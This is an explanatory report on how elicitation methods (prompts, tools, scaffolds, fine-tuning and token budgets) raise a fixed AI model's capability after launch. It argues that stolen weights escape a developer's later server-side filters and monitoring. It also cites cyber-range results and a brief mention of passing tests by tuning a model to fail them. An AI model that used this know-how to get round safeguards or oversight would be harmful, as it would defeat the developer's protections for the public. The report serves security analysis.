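# How released AI models gain capability after launch, how developers tighten safeguards, and what a thief of the weights would get

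## Background: a fixed model in changing surroundings

A released AI model can often do more a year after launch than it could at launch, because people find better instructions for it, connect it to tools, write programs that steer it through long tasks, and let it spend more computation on each one. The developer can respond by tightening the safeguards on the copy it offers to customers, for instance by blocking more kinds of request or watching accounts more closely. Someone who stole the file that holds the model could use any methods that had since become public, but the developer's later protections would not apply to the stolen copy. How much a thief would gain depends first on what the file contains.

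### What the weights are

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing nodes joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, the model makes predictions on an enormous body of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, says the first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The developer then refines the model for use in a cheaper stage called post-training, for example by rewarding answers that human raters prefer.

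A model's weights stop changing when training ends. To answer a question, a computer runs the user's text through the network and produces the reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. This process, called inference, reads the weights but does not change them, so a model that has answered a billion questions has the same weights as before, unless the developer has trained it again.

Those numbers hold what the model learned in training, so a copy of them is enough to run it. RAND (2024), a nonprofit policy research organisation, studied how to protect weights from theft and identified only two other things that a person holding them would need. One is computing power for inference, at an estimated cost of less than half a US cent per thousand tokens. The other is the architecture, the structure of the network before training. RAND judged the architecture harder to keep secret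 than the weights, and noted that an attacker might infer it from the weights' structure.

Training a model costs far more than running it. RAND cites a reported $78 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. At RAND's inference price, the same sum would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of text. A thief would avoid the training cost, but the stolen weights are enough to run the model only for someone with suitable hardware. RAND estimated that the weights of leading models take up terabytes of storage, and running a file of that size takes far more than a home computer.

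Weights are also a compact target. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights, which a company can isolate as a discrete digital object, with the know-how behind a model, which is scattered across code, documents, conversations and researchers' memories. Someone who copies the weights gets the product of that know-how and may learn some of the techniques from it, but does not get the team or anything the team works out later. In what follows, a *stolen copy* means the weights as they stood on the day of the theft, run outside the developer's control.

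### Same weights, different results

Suppose someone asks a model when the last ferry leaves a small island on a public holiday. If the model has to answer from memory, it can use only its weights, which hold at best an imprecise record of timetables that were online before its training ended. It gives a plausible time that may be years out of date.

The same model can also run inside a small program with a search tool. The model first writes a search query in an agreed format, which the program recognises. The program runs the search and pastes the page it finds, the current timetable, into the model's input. The model drafts an answer, and the program sends the draft back with an instruction to check it against the page. On this second pass, the model finds a note that the late boat does not run on holidays and corrects its answer. Its weights have not changed between the two attempts.

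The program in this example is a *scaffold*, also called a harness, which is software that runs a model in a loop, gives it tools and manages its memory. A scaffold can be as simple as an external calculator that makes a model better at arithmetic, an example from the glossary of the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025). It can also keep a model working for hours. In March 2024 METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, described the scaffolding of its test agents as a program that repeatedly lets the model choose between using a tool and taking another step of reasoning. Testers usually limit such a loop with a *token budget*, the amount of text the model may read and write on one task.

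*Elicitation* means getting a model to show what it can do, through the wording of the prompt, tools, scaffolds, extra computation or light further training. The last of these, usually called fine-tuning, changes the weights, but only slightly. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimate that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% of the original training cost. They call any technique that improves a model after its initial training a *post-training enhancement*, and sort the recent ones into five types: tool use, prompting methods, scaffolding, solution selection (producing several answers and keeping the best) and data generation (making new examples to train on). They also observe that a wide range of people could enhance a leading model in these ways, which makes the spread of such techniques hard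 to govern.

How capable a model is thus depends on the conditions in which it is used. *Effective capability* is what a model achieves with a given set of elicitation methods. A launch-day score measures effective capability with the methods the testers had at the time. A later team with a better scaffold may get a higher score from the same weights.

A failed test does not by itself show whether the model lacks an ability or the set-up got in the way. METR (2024) tried to separate these cases in its guidelines for evaluators. Its example of a failure that has little to do with ability is an agent that submits its answer without checking it, despite having plenty of its token budget left. A scaffold that displays the remaining budget and reminds the model to check would probably fix that. There is no obvious fix for a model that reasons wrongly about a tricky technical concept. METR also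 describes cases in between, such as an agent that checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget, where a fix for one task can do harm on another. METR based this sorting on reasoned guesswork from experience and had not tested it by experiment.

A model's surroundings have come to matter more in recent years. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training techniques and extra computation at the time of use, and less from making models larger. Much of this went into new models before their release, so it doesn't measure how much an old model gains afterwards. But it does mean that much of what people now see AI systems do comes from outside the first large training run.

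### Safeguards in the weights and around them

Customers of an AI company usually use a system that contains a model, rather than the model alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. The *served model* is the model as its developer currently offers it, including any safeguards. Developers can change it at any time, and many do, both by adjusting the surrounding software and by fine-tuning the weights further.

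Some safeguards against misuse are in the model's weights. A developer can train a model to decline harmful requests by rewarding refusals and penalising compliance. It can also write attacks on its own model and train the model to withstand them, which is called adversarial training. Or it can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model learns less of it. The 2026 report describes these safeguards as "baked into the model parameters". The network produces a trained refusal through the same calculation that produces a recipe or a poem.

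Other safeguards run outside the model, on the developer's servers. One filter may screen each request before it reaches the model, and another may screen the reply before it reaches the user. Monitoring systems look for patterns of misuse across conversations, and the developer can close customer accounts that these systems flag. The developer can replace any of these programs and procedures without changing the model's weights.

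A user who asks for help with a weapon and is refused may be unable to tell whether the model declined or a filter stepped in. The difference matters if the weights are stolen, because trained refusals are part of the weights and are copied with them, while filters, monitoring and account controls stay on the developer's servers.

The same holds when a company publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a paper on testing such *open-weight models*, points out that access rules cannot apply to weights that everyone has, and that nobody can control the inputs and outputs of a model that users run themselves.

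### The argument about theft

With these terms in place, the argument has three premises:

1. After a model's launch, publicly known elicitation methods improve, so that the same weights achieve more.
2. Developers respond by tightening the safeguards on the served model.
3. Someone who has stolen the weights can use the improved methods and does not receive the tighter safeguards.

If all three hold, the stolen copy comes to do more for its holder than the served model does for an ordinary customer, and the gap grows with time even if the thief never breaks in again or invents anything. A developer that judged a theft by the model's launch-day scores would then underestimate its seriousness, because the harm depends partly on methods developed after those tests.

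The idea that a fixed model can gain capability goes back at least to March 2024, when METR published several documents on testing models for dangerous autonomy. Its elicitation guidelines gave three reasons for testing a model with some enhancement rather than as it comes. First, somebody might modify the model to improve it, for example if it is "open-sourced, stolen, or can be modified by lab employees". Second, even if theft is impossible, users of a widely deployed model will try many approaches, and testers cannot easily set an upper limit on what clever prompting and tooling might achieve. Third, active elicitation makes it harder for a developer to pass a test by adjusting the model to fail those particular tasks.

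The accompanying evaluation protocol from METR (2024) describes the thief as a human who steals the weights, then prompts or fine-tunes the model to carry out harmful tasks on its own. The protocol advises developers to adjust a measured score for what the model might reach after further months of elicitation. In a report on a small experiment with GPT-4 agents, METR connected this adjustment to a *safety margin*, the distance a developer keeps between measured capability and the level it considers dangerous. The margin has to allow for enhancements by the developer and by malicious or reckless outsiders, "particularly if model weights are stolen". These documents are mainly about measurement, and METR left the choice of precautions largely to a separate protocol. This report goes a step further by comparing the stolen model with a served model whose safeguards keep tightening.

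METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety policies that twelve AI developers had published by December 2025. All twelve include safeguards on deployed models and eleven include security for the weights, but only seven include an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities in testing. The counts cover only whether a policy contains an element, not how well the company carries it out. The policies list these elements separately, but the argument about theft concerns how they interact, because safeguards that a developer deploys after the weights are stolen do not reach the stolen copy.

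Each premise is an empirical claim that can be partly false. Elicitation methods may improve a lot on some tasks and hardly at all on others, and companies may keep the best ones private. Developers may tighten safeguards against one kind of misuse while relaxing them elsewhere, or tighten them for reasons unrelated to better elicitation. A thief may lack the hardware or skill to apply a public method, and a method tuned to newer models may do little for an old one.

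One part of the argument can also be wrong while another holds. If elicitation stopped improving on launch day, a stolen copy would be no more capable a year later, but it would still escape every filter the developer added in that year. If developers never tightened safeguards, the served model and the stolen copy would both gain from better methods, and the thief's advantage would be escaping the filters present at launch.

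## How prompts, tools, scaffolds and light training raise performance

The first premise of the argument about theft is that the same weights achieve more as methods improve. Davidson and colleagues distinguish five types of method. Prompting and scaffolds leave the weights unchanged, but training on better data changes them, and some tools and selection methods also need light fine-tuning.

### Prompts

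The easiest way to improve a model's performance is to write a better prompt. In few-shot prompting, the user puts a few solved examples before the question, and the model tends to continue the pattern. OpenAI tested this in 2020 on GPT-3, which came in several sizes. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, a version with 6.7 billion weights scored higher with examples than the 175-billion-weight version did without them. On two other tests, the examples helped only about as much as doubling the model's size, and the smallest versions gained little.

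In chain-of-thought prompting, the user gives the model examples with the reasoning written out, and the model then writes out its own reasoning before it answers. Each intermediate result becomes part of the text that the model reads when it produces the next token, so it can work towards the answer in steps. The reply can be ten times longer and costs correspondingly more to produce. The method works well for arithmetic and puzzles with several steps, but helps much less with questions that depend on recalling a fact.

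### Tools

A model can use tools for work that a neural network does badly, such as long multiplication, or can't do at all, such as looking up today's news. The prompt lists the tools and the format for calling each one, and the scaffold carries out the calls, as it did with the search in the ferry example.

Toolformer, a 2023 model with 6.7 billion weights, shows how uneven the benefit of tools can be. Its developers fine-tuned it to use a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translator and a calendar. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this took about 0.1% of the original training computation. Toolformer then outscored GPT-3, a model 26 times its size, on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. It did not improve significantly at translation, despite having a translator. Smaller versions struggled to learn to use the tools, because a model has to identify when a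 tool would help and write a sensible request.

### Scaffolds and the agent loop

By default, a language model takes in one piece of text and produces another. This works better for answering a question than for doing a job with many steps, where each step depends on the result of the last. The scaffold's loop is meant for such jobs.

As an example, take a program that a village library uses to work out when books are due back. A volunteer finds that loans made in late February sometimes get the wrong date, and asks an AI agent to fix it. The job might go as follows:

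1. The scaffold gives the model the complaint and a list of tools. The model writes a plan: reproduce the fault, find the calculation, correct it and run the program's tests.
2. The model writes a tool call asking to open the file that handles loans, and the scaffold opens it. Anthropic's *Text editor tool*, a page of documentation for programmers, describes a ready-made tool of this kind, with a setting that limits how much of a large file the model sees.
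3. The scaffold adds the file's contents to the model's input. The calculation turns out to give February 28 days in every year. The model opens several other files to see what else depends on it.
4. By now the history of the job nearly fills the context window, which is the most text the model can read at once. The scaffold asks the model for a summary, deletes the older history, and continues with the summary and the last few steps.
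5. The model edits the calculation and runs the tests. One fails because renewals still follow the old rule, and the scaffold adds the error message to the input. The model corrects the renewals too, and this time every test passes.

The loop gives the model feedback on its own work and a memory of what it has done, and a fault in either can hurt its performance. *T1* (2026), a report on training agents for long command-line tasks, describes a mismatch between two settings that made 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary fail, leaving the agents with only a short fragment of their history. They repeated work they had already finished, and the average job grew from 22 turns to 30.

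Agents can also misjudge how much to investigate. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts on ProgramBench, where an agent must rebuild an existing program from scratch and can run the original to see how it behaves. When rebuilding jq, a tool for processing data, an agent with a minimal scaffold ran the original 133 times but passed only 25% of the tests. With a fuller scaffold, it ran the original 43 times and passed 68%. On a calendar program, the agent with the minimal scaffold investigated too little, examining the original only 3 times before writing its version, and passed 62% of the tests. With the fuller scaffold, it examined the original 45 times and passed 75%. The researchers picked these two cases as illustrations, but the cases show how a scaffold can help without simply making the model do more.

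Some scaffolds search among possible actions. LATS, an agent design from 2023, tries several, rates the outcomes and continues from the most promising. On a coding test, GPT-3.5 with LATS outscored the newer GPT-4 with a simple prompt, but used about 80 times the usual computation per answer.

### Choosing among several answers

Solution selection works because a model that gets a problem wrong once may get it right on another try. The simplest method is majority voting, which picks the most common answer. A more elaborate method uses a verifier, a copy of the model fine-tuned to judge answers.

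In 2021, researchers built a verifier for school mathematics problems. They had a GPT-3 model attempt 7,500 problems 100 times each, then fine-tuned it to predict which solutions were correct. On new problems, the original model wrote 100 solutions and the verifier chose the one it rated highest. With the verifier, a model with 6 billion weights outscored one with 175 billion weights fine-tuned to answer directly.

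Selection cannot help if every candidate is wrong, and it often misses the best one. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) measured this loss on MLE-bench, a set of past contests in building machine-learning systems. When an agent made many independent attempts and submitted the one that did best in its own checks, it placed almost 7 percentile points lower against human entrants than its best attempt would have. Some of that loss is unavoidable because the agent's checks are noisy.

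### Better examples to train on

The results of fine-tuning depend heavily on the examples. In 2022, Google researchers fine-tuned PaLM, their large language model, on scientific papers to improve its mathematics. They kept the symbols that equations need, which standard methods of cleaning web text often remove. A fine-tuned version with 8 billion weights outscored the ordinary 540-billion version on MATH, a set of difficult competition problems. The fine-tuning took about 10% of the original training computation, far more than most enhancements.

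Models can also write their own training examples. In another 2022 experiment, models invented programming puzzles and solved them, a computer ran the solutions, and the researchers trained the models on those that worked. In a related test, a small model solved 7.5% of problems before training on a larger model's solutions, 21.5% after training on unchecked solutions, and 38.2% after training on checked ones. Automatic checks exist for code but not for most subjects. Imitating a stronger model's explanations doesn't require such checks. It can improve an older model, but not the strongest model of the day.

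How much light training can improve a model also depends on the abilities the model already has. The Interconnects newsletter article *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* argues that post-training mostly draws out abilities that the model acquired in the first, large stage of training. Its example is OLMoE Instruct, an openly released model whose average test score rose from 35 to 48 between two versions, although most of the first stage stayed the same. The article acknowledges that post-training can also teach new skills, and that it is hard to tell whether a skill is new. If its main claim is right, stolen weights already contain much of the ability that later methods bring out.

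### Compute-equivalent gain

These results are hard to compare, since ten extra points on a mathematics test may mean more or less than ten on a test of general knowledge. Davidson and colleagues therefore estimated how much extra training computation would have produced the same improvement, and called this the *compute-equivalent gain*. Suppose a model trained with computation C reaches a certain score with an enhancement, and an unenhanced model would need computation C′ to reach the same score. Then:

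compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

A gain of 5 means the enhancement improved performance as much as training with five times the computation would have. The definition assumes that both models make the best use of their training computation.

Toolformer is the simpler of two examples. Its training took an estimated 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations, while GPT-3's took about 3.1 × 10²³, roughly 20 times as many. Toolformer still scored higher than GPT-3 on facts, arithmetic and dates. To match it on those tests, an unenhanced model would therefore need more than 20 times Toolformer's training computation, which is a gain of more than 20. This lower bound is rough because the two models differ in more than their tools and training computation. On translation, the gain was 1, meaning no improvement.

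The other case is an improvement to verifiers. The 2021 verifier learned only from whether a solution's final answer was right, so a lucky guess counted as good reasoning. In 2023, researchers instead trained a verifier on human judgements of each step, and the score on a mathematics test rose by about 8 percentage points. No model without the improvement had exactly that score, so Davidson and colleagues used a trend to estimate how much extra training computation would have had the same effect. With the older kind of verifier, a model trained with 200 times the computation scored 72% rather than 52%, a difference of 20 points. They assumed that multiplying the computation by a given factor always adds the same number of points. Each point then requires multiplying the computation by 200^(1/20), or about 1.3, and 8 points correspond to a factor of 200^(8/20), which is about 8 and matches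 the number of points only by coincidence.

The survey dates from December 2023, and its overall result is now history. Most of the enhancements had a gain above 5 and some were above 20, at the low fine-tuning costs mentioned earlier. The estimates for the cases described here were:

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost (share of original training) | Computation per answer |
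|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | above 26 on SuperGLUE, about 2 on two other tests | none | 5 to 50 times as much |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | about 9 on several tests | none | up to 10 times as much |
| Toolformer | above 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates; 1 on translation | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| LATS agent | above 10 on a coding test | none | about 80 times as much |
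| Verifier choosing among 100 answers | above 26 on a mathematics test | about 0.05% | 200 times as much |
| Verifier trained on each step | about 8 on a mathematics test | about 0.001% | same as with the older verifier |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific papers | about 5 on science tests, above 67 on hard mathematics | about 10% | unchanged |

Davidson and colleagues placed little confidence in any single figure. They ran no experiments and relied on data published by other researchers, who had reason to choose tests that favored their own methods. The comparison models were sometimes weak. PaLM's largest version was trained too little for its size, which made extra computation look less useful and chain-of-thought prompting look better. When they repeated the estimate with data from other models, the gain on seven tests was only between 1.2 and 2, and the eighth gave no meaningful figure.

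A high gain can also mean that extra training barely helps on a particular test. The trend method gave a gain of 1,200,000 on MATH for the cleaned scientific papers combined with majority voting. The survey describes some of these estimates as implausibly high. Most enhancements are narrow, whereas more training tends to help with nearly everything.

There is often no sound figure for scaffolds, because a bare model cannot run code or browse the web however long it is trained, so C′ does not exist for tasks that need those things. The survey also left open how much performance improves when methods are combined. It suggested that returns probably diminish, with the joint gain well below the product of the separate gains, but it had too little data to test this.

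### What scaffolds add to newer models

The survey's figures come mostly from models and methods of 2020 to 2023, and they do not carry over directly to current ones. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an estimate by Anthropic that post-training enhancements improve efficiency about threefold a year, but describes it as informal. The firmest recent evidence comes from experiments in which researchers keep the model the same, change the scaffold and report the difference in score.

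Hu and colleagues tested ten open-weight models from two Chinese families, Qwen and DeepSeek. They ran each model with mini-SWE-agent, which offers little more than a command line, and with OpenCode, a full coding product. On repairing reported bugs, OpenCode's advantage shrank from about 6 percentage points with the weakest Qwen model to under 3 with the strongest. The strongest DeepSeek model scored 34.3% with OpenCode and 33.7% with mini-SWE-agent. The pattern reversed on rebuilding whole programs, where only the newest models consistently did better with OpenCode. One explanation the researchers offer is that developers may have trained recent models specifically on bug repair, so they need less help with it.

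They also built their own scaffold and added its parts one at a time. With Qwen3.7-Max on ProgramBench, dedicated tools for reading and editing files added 4.6 points, and helper agents with task-specific jobs added 5.9. Compressing the history lowered the score by 4.9, probably because it removed details that the model needed later. All the parts together added 7.4 points, less than the sum of the two best. The strongest DeepSeek model showed the same pattern. This fits the diminishing returns that Davidson and colleagues suspected, though the full scaffold also included parts that lowered the score on their own.

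Brilliantov and colleagues found by far the largest gain when a model could run code and read files itself, instead of replying in a chat while another program ran its code. Once it could, no search strategy or team of agents improved results significantly. With GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, a single agent in one long session won medals in 62.5% of contests, against 47.1% for the best of four published scaffolds. The researchers built this simple agent on OpenCode, which Hu and colleagues used as their elaborate scaffold, so the two studies are compatible if a good working environment helps and further layers on top of it do not. In the contests, further layers may still help weaker models, since one of the published scaffolds did slightly better than the single agent with the smaller Gemma 4 31B, though within the margin of error.

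For the strongest models, a scaffold that provides only a command line may be enough on some tasks. *SWE-Serve* (2026), a benchmark of work on the software that runs AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 in their makers' own scaffolds and in mini-SWE-agent, which provides only a command line. Both scored 75.5% in mini-SWE-agent, against 73.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's scaffold and 69.8% for Opus 5 in Anthropic's. The benchmark has only 53 tasks, so the difference for GPT-5.6 Sol means little. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), where agents fine-tune other models, the makers' scaffolds beat the OpenCode scaffold in all but one comparison, although most of the OpenCode results came from single runs.

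New versions of a scaffold do not necessarily improve results either. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) tested 35 releases of coding-agent software with the same model. According to Brilliantov and colleagues, it found no statistically significant improvement on SWE-bench, a standard set of bug-repair tasks.

Weaker models have more to gain, and stronger models can help them. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) had various AI models write scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, a small model. The best scaffold raised its score by a large and statistically reliable amount, and scaffolds written by stronger models helped more than those GPT-5.4-mini wrote for itself. An old model could likewise benefit from scaffolds written by models that did not exist when its developer tested it.

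### How scaffold functions move into the weights

Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that elaborate scaffolds have become redundant because developers now train models to do the same work without them. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks for written reasoning in each prompt, was an early example. Developers gave models mathematics problems, let them try different approaches and rewarded correct answers. Models trained this way learn to write out long reasoning unprompted, as Interconnects describes.

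Developers train agents in a similar way. They run a model in a loop like the one in the library example and reward it for a successful result, such as passing the tests at the end. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the series of steps that succeeded more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) lists real software tasks among the training material, including proposing changes to a program and reviewing changes proposed by others.

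Training can also teach a model to manage its memory. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) describes that model as the company's first "natively trained" to work across several context windows through compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported OpenAI's claim that the model could work on one task for more than 24 hours in internal tests, and noted that the company gave no details of the work.

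*CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this kind of training. When little space remains in the context window, the model has to summarise its goal, completed steps, unresolved errors and next steps. It then continues from that summary and its two most recent turns. The whole attempt earns a reward if the task succeeds, and the summaries are not scored separately. A summary that omits an important file name tends to lead to failure, so training makes such omissions rarer.

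The quality of the summaries matters a good deal. When the same model did the bug repairs, changing only the model that wrote the summaries raised the success rate from 49% to 55.5%. GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model, used summaries both before and after training, and the training raised its success rate by 6.6 points to 66.4%. Some of that gain may come from practice at coding rather than at summarising. GLM-5.2, which did so well in a single long session for Brilliantov and colleagues, was trained partly with this method.

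Without such training, models often perform worse when they manage their own memory. *Continuous Context Management* (2026) had leading models replace their history with an updated summary at every turn. They could do this without special training and used far less context, but most scored lower on their tasks.

Training cannot always fully replace a scaffold. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) trained student models to match teachers that worked with a scaffold. Students performed worse than teachers of the same size, but the gap narrowed or closed when students were larger, wrote out longer reasoning or had simpler scaffolds to match. The paper also gives a mathematical reason. If an unproven assumption about which problems are hard to compute is true, a scaffold that searches can solve problems that a model limited to short reasoning cannot.

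Training of this kind improves only the weights that go through it. Someone who stole an older model would have to supply the missing functions through a scaffold or repeat the training. Li and colleagues used openly available training data and software, so the method is public, but it takes much more skill and hardware than writing a new prompt.

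## What more computation per task adds

Using more computation on a task requires less skill than any other elicitation method. The user raises the token budget or runs the model again. This doesn't depend on any new invention, so someone who holds an old model can do it at any time.

### One long attempt or many short ones

A user can use more computation on a single long attempt, which gives the model room to test its work and correct mistakes, as the agent in the library example did when a test failed. The user can also divide the same computation among many short attempts. Each one starts from scratch, without the errors or the progress of earlier attempts.

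The value of repeated attempts follows from a simple formula. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no influence on the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Therefore:

probability of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 10% and k is 10, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.9^10, or about 35%, which leaves a 65% chance of at least one success. Twenty attempts raise the chance of success to 88%, and fifty raise it to more than 99%.

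These figures hold only if repeated attempts don't all fail on the same problems. A test score of 10% may mean that a model has a 10% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, or that it always solves one problem in ten and never solves the others. In the first case, ten attempts per problem raise the share solved at least once to about 65%. In the second, the share stays at 10% however many attempts the model makes. Most real tests fall between these two cases.

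Someone also has to recognise which attempt succeeded. Running tests may be enough for a computer program, but a user who gets ten different answers to a medical question still has to work out which one is right, if any.

*InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can organise scattered information, ran GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, three times on each task. Combining the three runs by majority vote raised the average score by 0.5 points, and combining them by consensus lowered it by 0.2. Both methods used three times as many tokens as a single run. Using the answer key to pick the best run raised the score by 4.5 points, so the runs contained better answers, but neither method made much use of them. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) similarly found that ten leading models often produced a correct answer in one of several attempts but then failed to choose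 it.

### The UK AI Security Institute's experiments

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran several studies of larger computation budgets in 2026. AISI conducted the first with Irregular, an AI security company, and published it in March as *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Each organization tested models released in or before November 2025 on part of its private collection of cybersecurity tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns. The scaffolds condensed the history of long attempts.

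Recent models benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at AISI's limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. AISI notes that its samples were too small for precise success rates, and that it could not fully separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

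AISI also studied longer tasks on *cyber ranges*, which are simulated computer networks. Its *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on a 32-step range and a 7-step range. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. The operator needed no particular technical skill to get this gain.

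The 59% is almost certainly a relative increase. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 completed 9.8 steps on average with 10 million tokens, and a relative gain of 59% would bring that to about 16, which is plausible. A gain of 59 percentage points would add 19 of the 32 steps on the larger range, yet the best single run completed only 22.

Newer models have since gone further. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a recent version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed the larger range in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July summary of work across several fields, reported that no model completed this range with fewer than 30 million tokens. The networks in these tests are small and undefended, so the results do not carry over directly to real networks.

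The July summary gives two more results that people often quote. The first is that performance on software tasks increased by about 25% when the token budget rose from 1 million to 10 million. AISI does not say whether this is a relative increase or a gain in percentage points. If the starting score were 50%, a relative increase would bring it to 62.5%, while a gain in percentage points would bring it to 75%.

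The full study behind the summary does use percentage points, but for different ranges. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, with the same simple scaffold and very large compute budgets. The models made ten attempts at each task. Within an attempt, they could submit an answer, reconsider and submit another. In half the attempts, the scaffold told them whether each answer was right, and in the other half it only confirmed saving it.

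The study compared scores at the largest budget that published tests typically use with scores at its own higher limit. It also compared one long attempt with ten short ones that shared the same total budget:

| Test | Subject | Budget, from typical to highest (tokens) | Average gain (points) | One long attempt | Ten short attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | command-line tasks | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
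| SWE-Bench Pro | software engineering | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath | advanced mathematics | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert-level questions | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench | medical conversations | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

On the two software tests, the gains beyond typical budgets are tiny. If the July figure of 25% is right, nearly all of that improvement comes at budgets that some published tests already allow. The FrontierMath gain is much larger but very uncertain, with a margin of error of 11 points either way on a sample of only 12 problems.

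The scoring was also generous. An attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was right, even if the model hadn't identified that answer as correct and later replaced it. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the attempts without feedback, success rates fell on most of the tests. The last column of the table has the same weakness, because a task counts as solved there if any of the ten attempts succeeded. For HealthBench, whose scores are continuous, success in the last two columns means reaching the median score.

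The other much-quoted result from July is AISI's estimate that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens extends the strongest models' *80% time horizon* on cybersecurity tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need.

The 14-hour figure is a rough estimate. In May, the longest task in AISI's collection took experts 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. Without the limit of 2.5 million tokens, the best models succeeded so often that AISI considered their horizons impossible to calculate. The July estimate comes from a curve fitted to the results, and its upper end probably lies beyond any task the models attempted. The evidence that the horizon grows several times longer is much stronger than the evidence for the exact number of hours.

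### Why each doubling adds a similar amount

In the March study, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings of the budget, so each adds a little over 5 points. The same gain takes 2 million extra tokens in the first doubling and 25 million in the last.

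*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) measured the share of a test's problems that models solved at least once, and found that it usually rose smoothly over a wide range of attempts. On a single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks quickly as attempts accumulate, but a test's problems vary in difficulty. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) traced the smooth rise to the hardest problems, where a single attempt has only a tiny chance of success.

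In a hypothetical test, a model has a 10% chance per attempt of solving each problem in one half and a 0.1% chance for each problem in the other half. With one attempt at each problem, it solves about 5% of them. With 10 attempts it solves 33%, with 100 attempts 55%, and with 1,000 attempts 82%. Each tenfold increase adds between 20 and 30 percentage points, because the model begins to solve the harder problems as fewer easier ones remain unsolved.

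A larger token budget for each attempt also lets agents complete longer tasks. For 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, AISI compared the time a skilled person would need with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to succeed. A task that takes a person twice as long needs roughly 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens, although individual tasks vary a lot. AISI has checked this only for software and cybersecurity.

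Other research suggests that the rule is too optimistic at very large budgets. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It measured progress in Elo points, a chess rating scale on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. The scale suits the comparison with independent attempts because a side that makes ten times as many attempts as the other is ten times as likely to produce the best one. Each tenfold increase in attempts is therefore worth exactly 400 points.

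Every system kept improving over the whole range of token budgets. But the gain from each tenfold increase peaked and then shrank, so at large budgets the agents improved more slowly than the logarithmic rule predicts. It makes sense to start again once further tokens would help a new attempt more than the current one. The study used this point to decide how many attempts to run and how long each should be.

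### Where a larger budget stops helping

HealthBench is the clearest case of a plateau. All six models in the study by McFadyen and colleagues stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens, and continuing to 10 million added only 0.3 points. The models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Ten short attempts did much better than one long attempt, but a user benefits only if someone can tell which answer is best.

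A lack of feedback is one likely cause. An agent that writes a program can run it and see an error, but a model that gives advice on a written medical case gets no sign that the advice is wrong. The experiment partly tested this explanation by running the models with and without feedback on whether their answers were right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the answers after the first raised the success rate by 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 points without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the figures were 16.0 and 12.7. Feedback made no statistically significant difference on the other three tests, including HealthBench, so a lack of it cannot be the whole explanation. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that HealthBench may also depend more on knowledge, which a longer attempt does not supply, or that the scaffold and the automated grading may be responsible.

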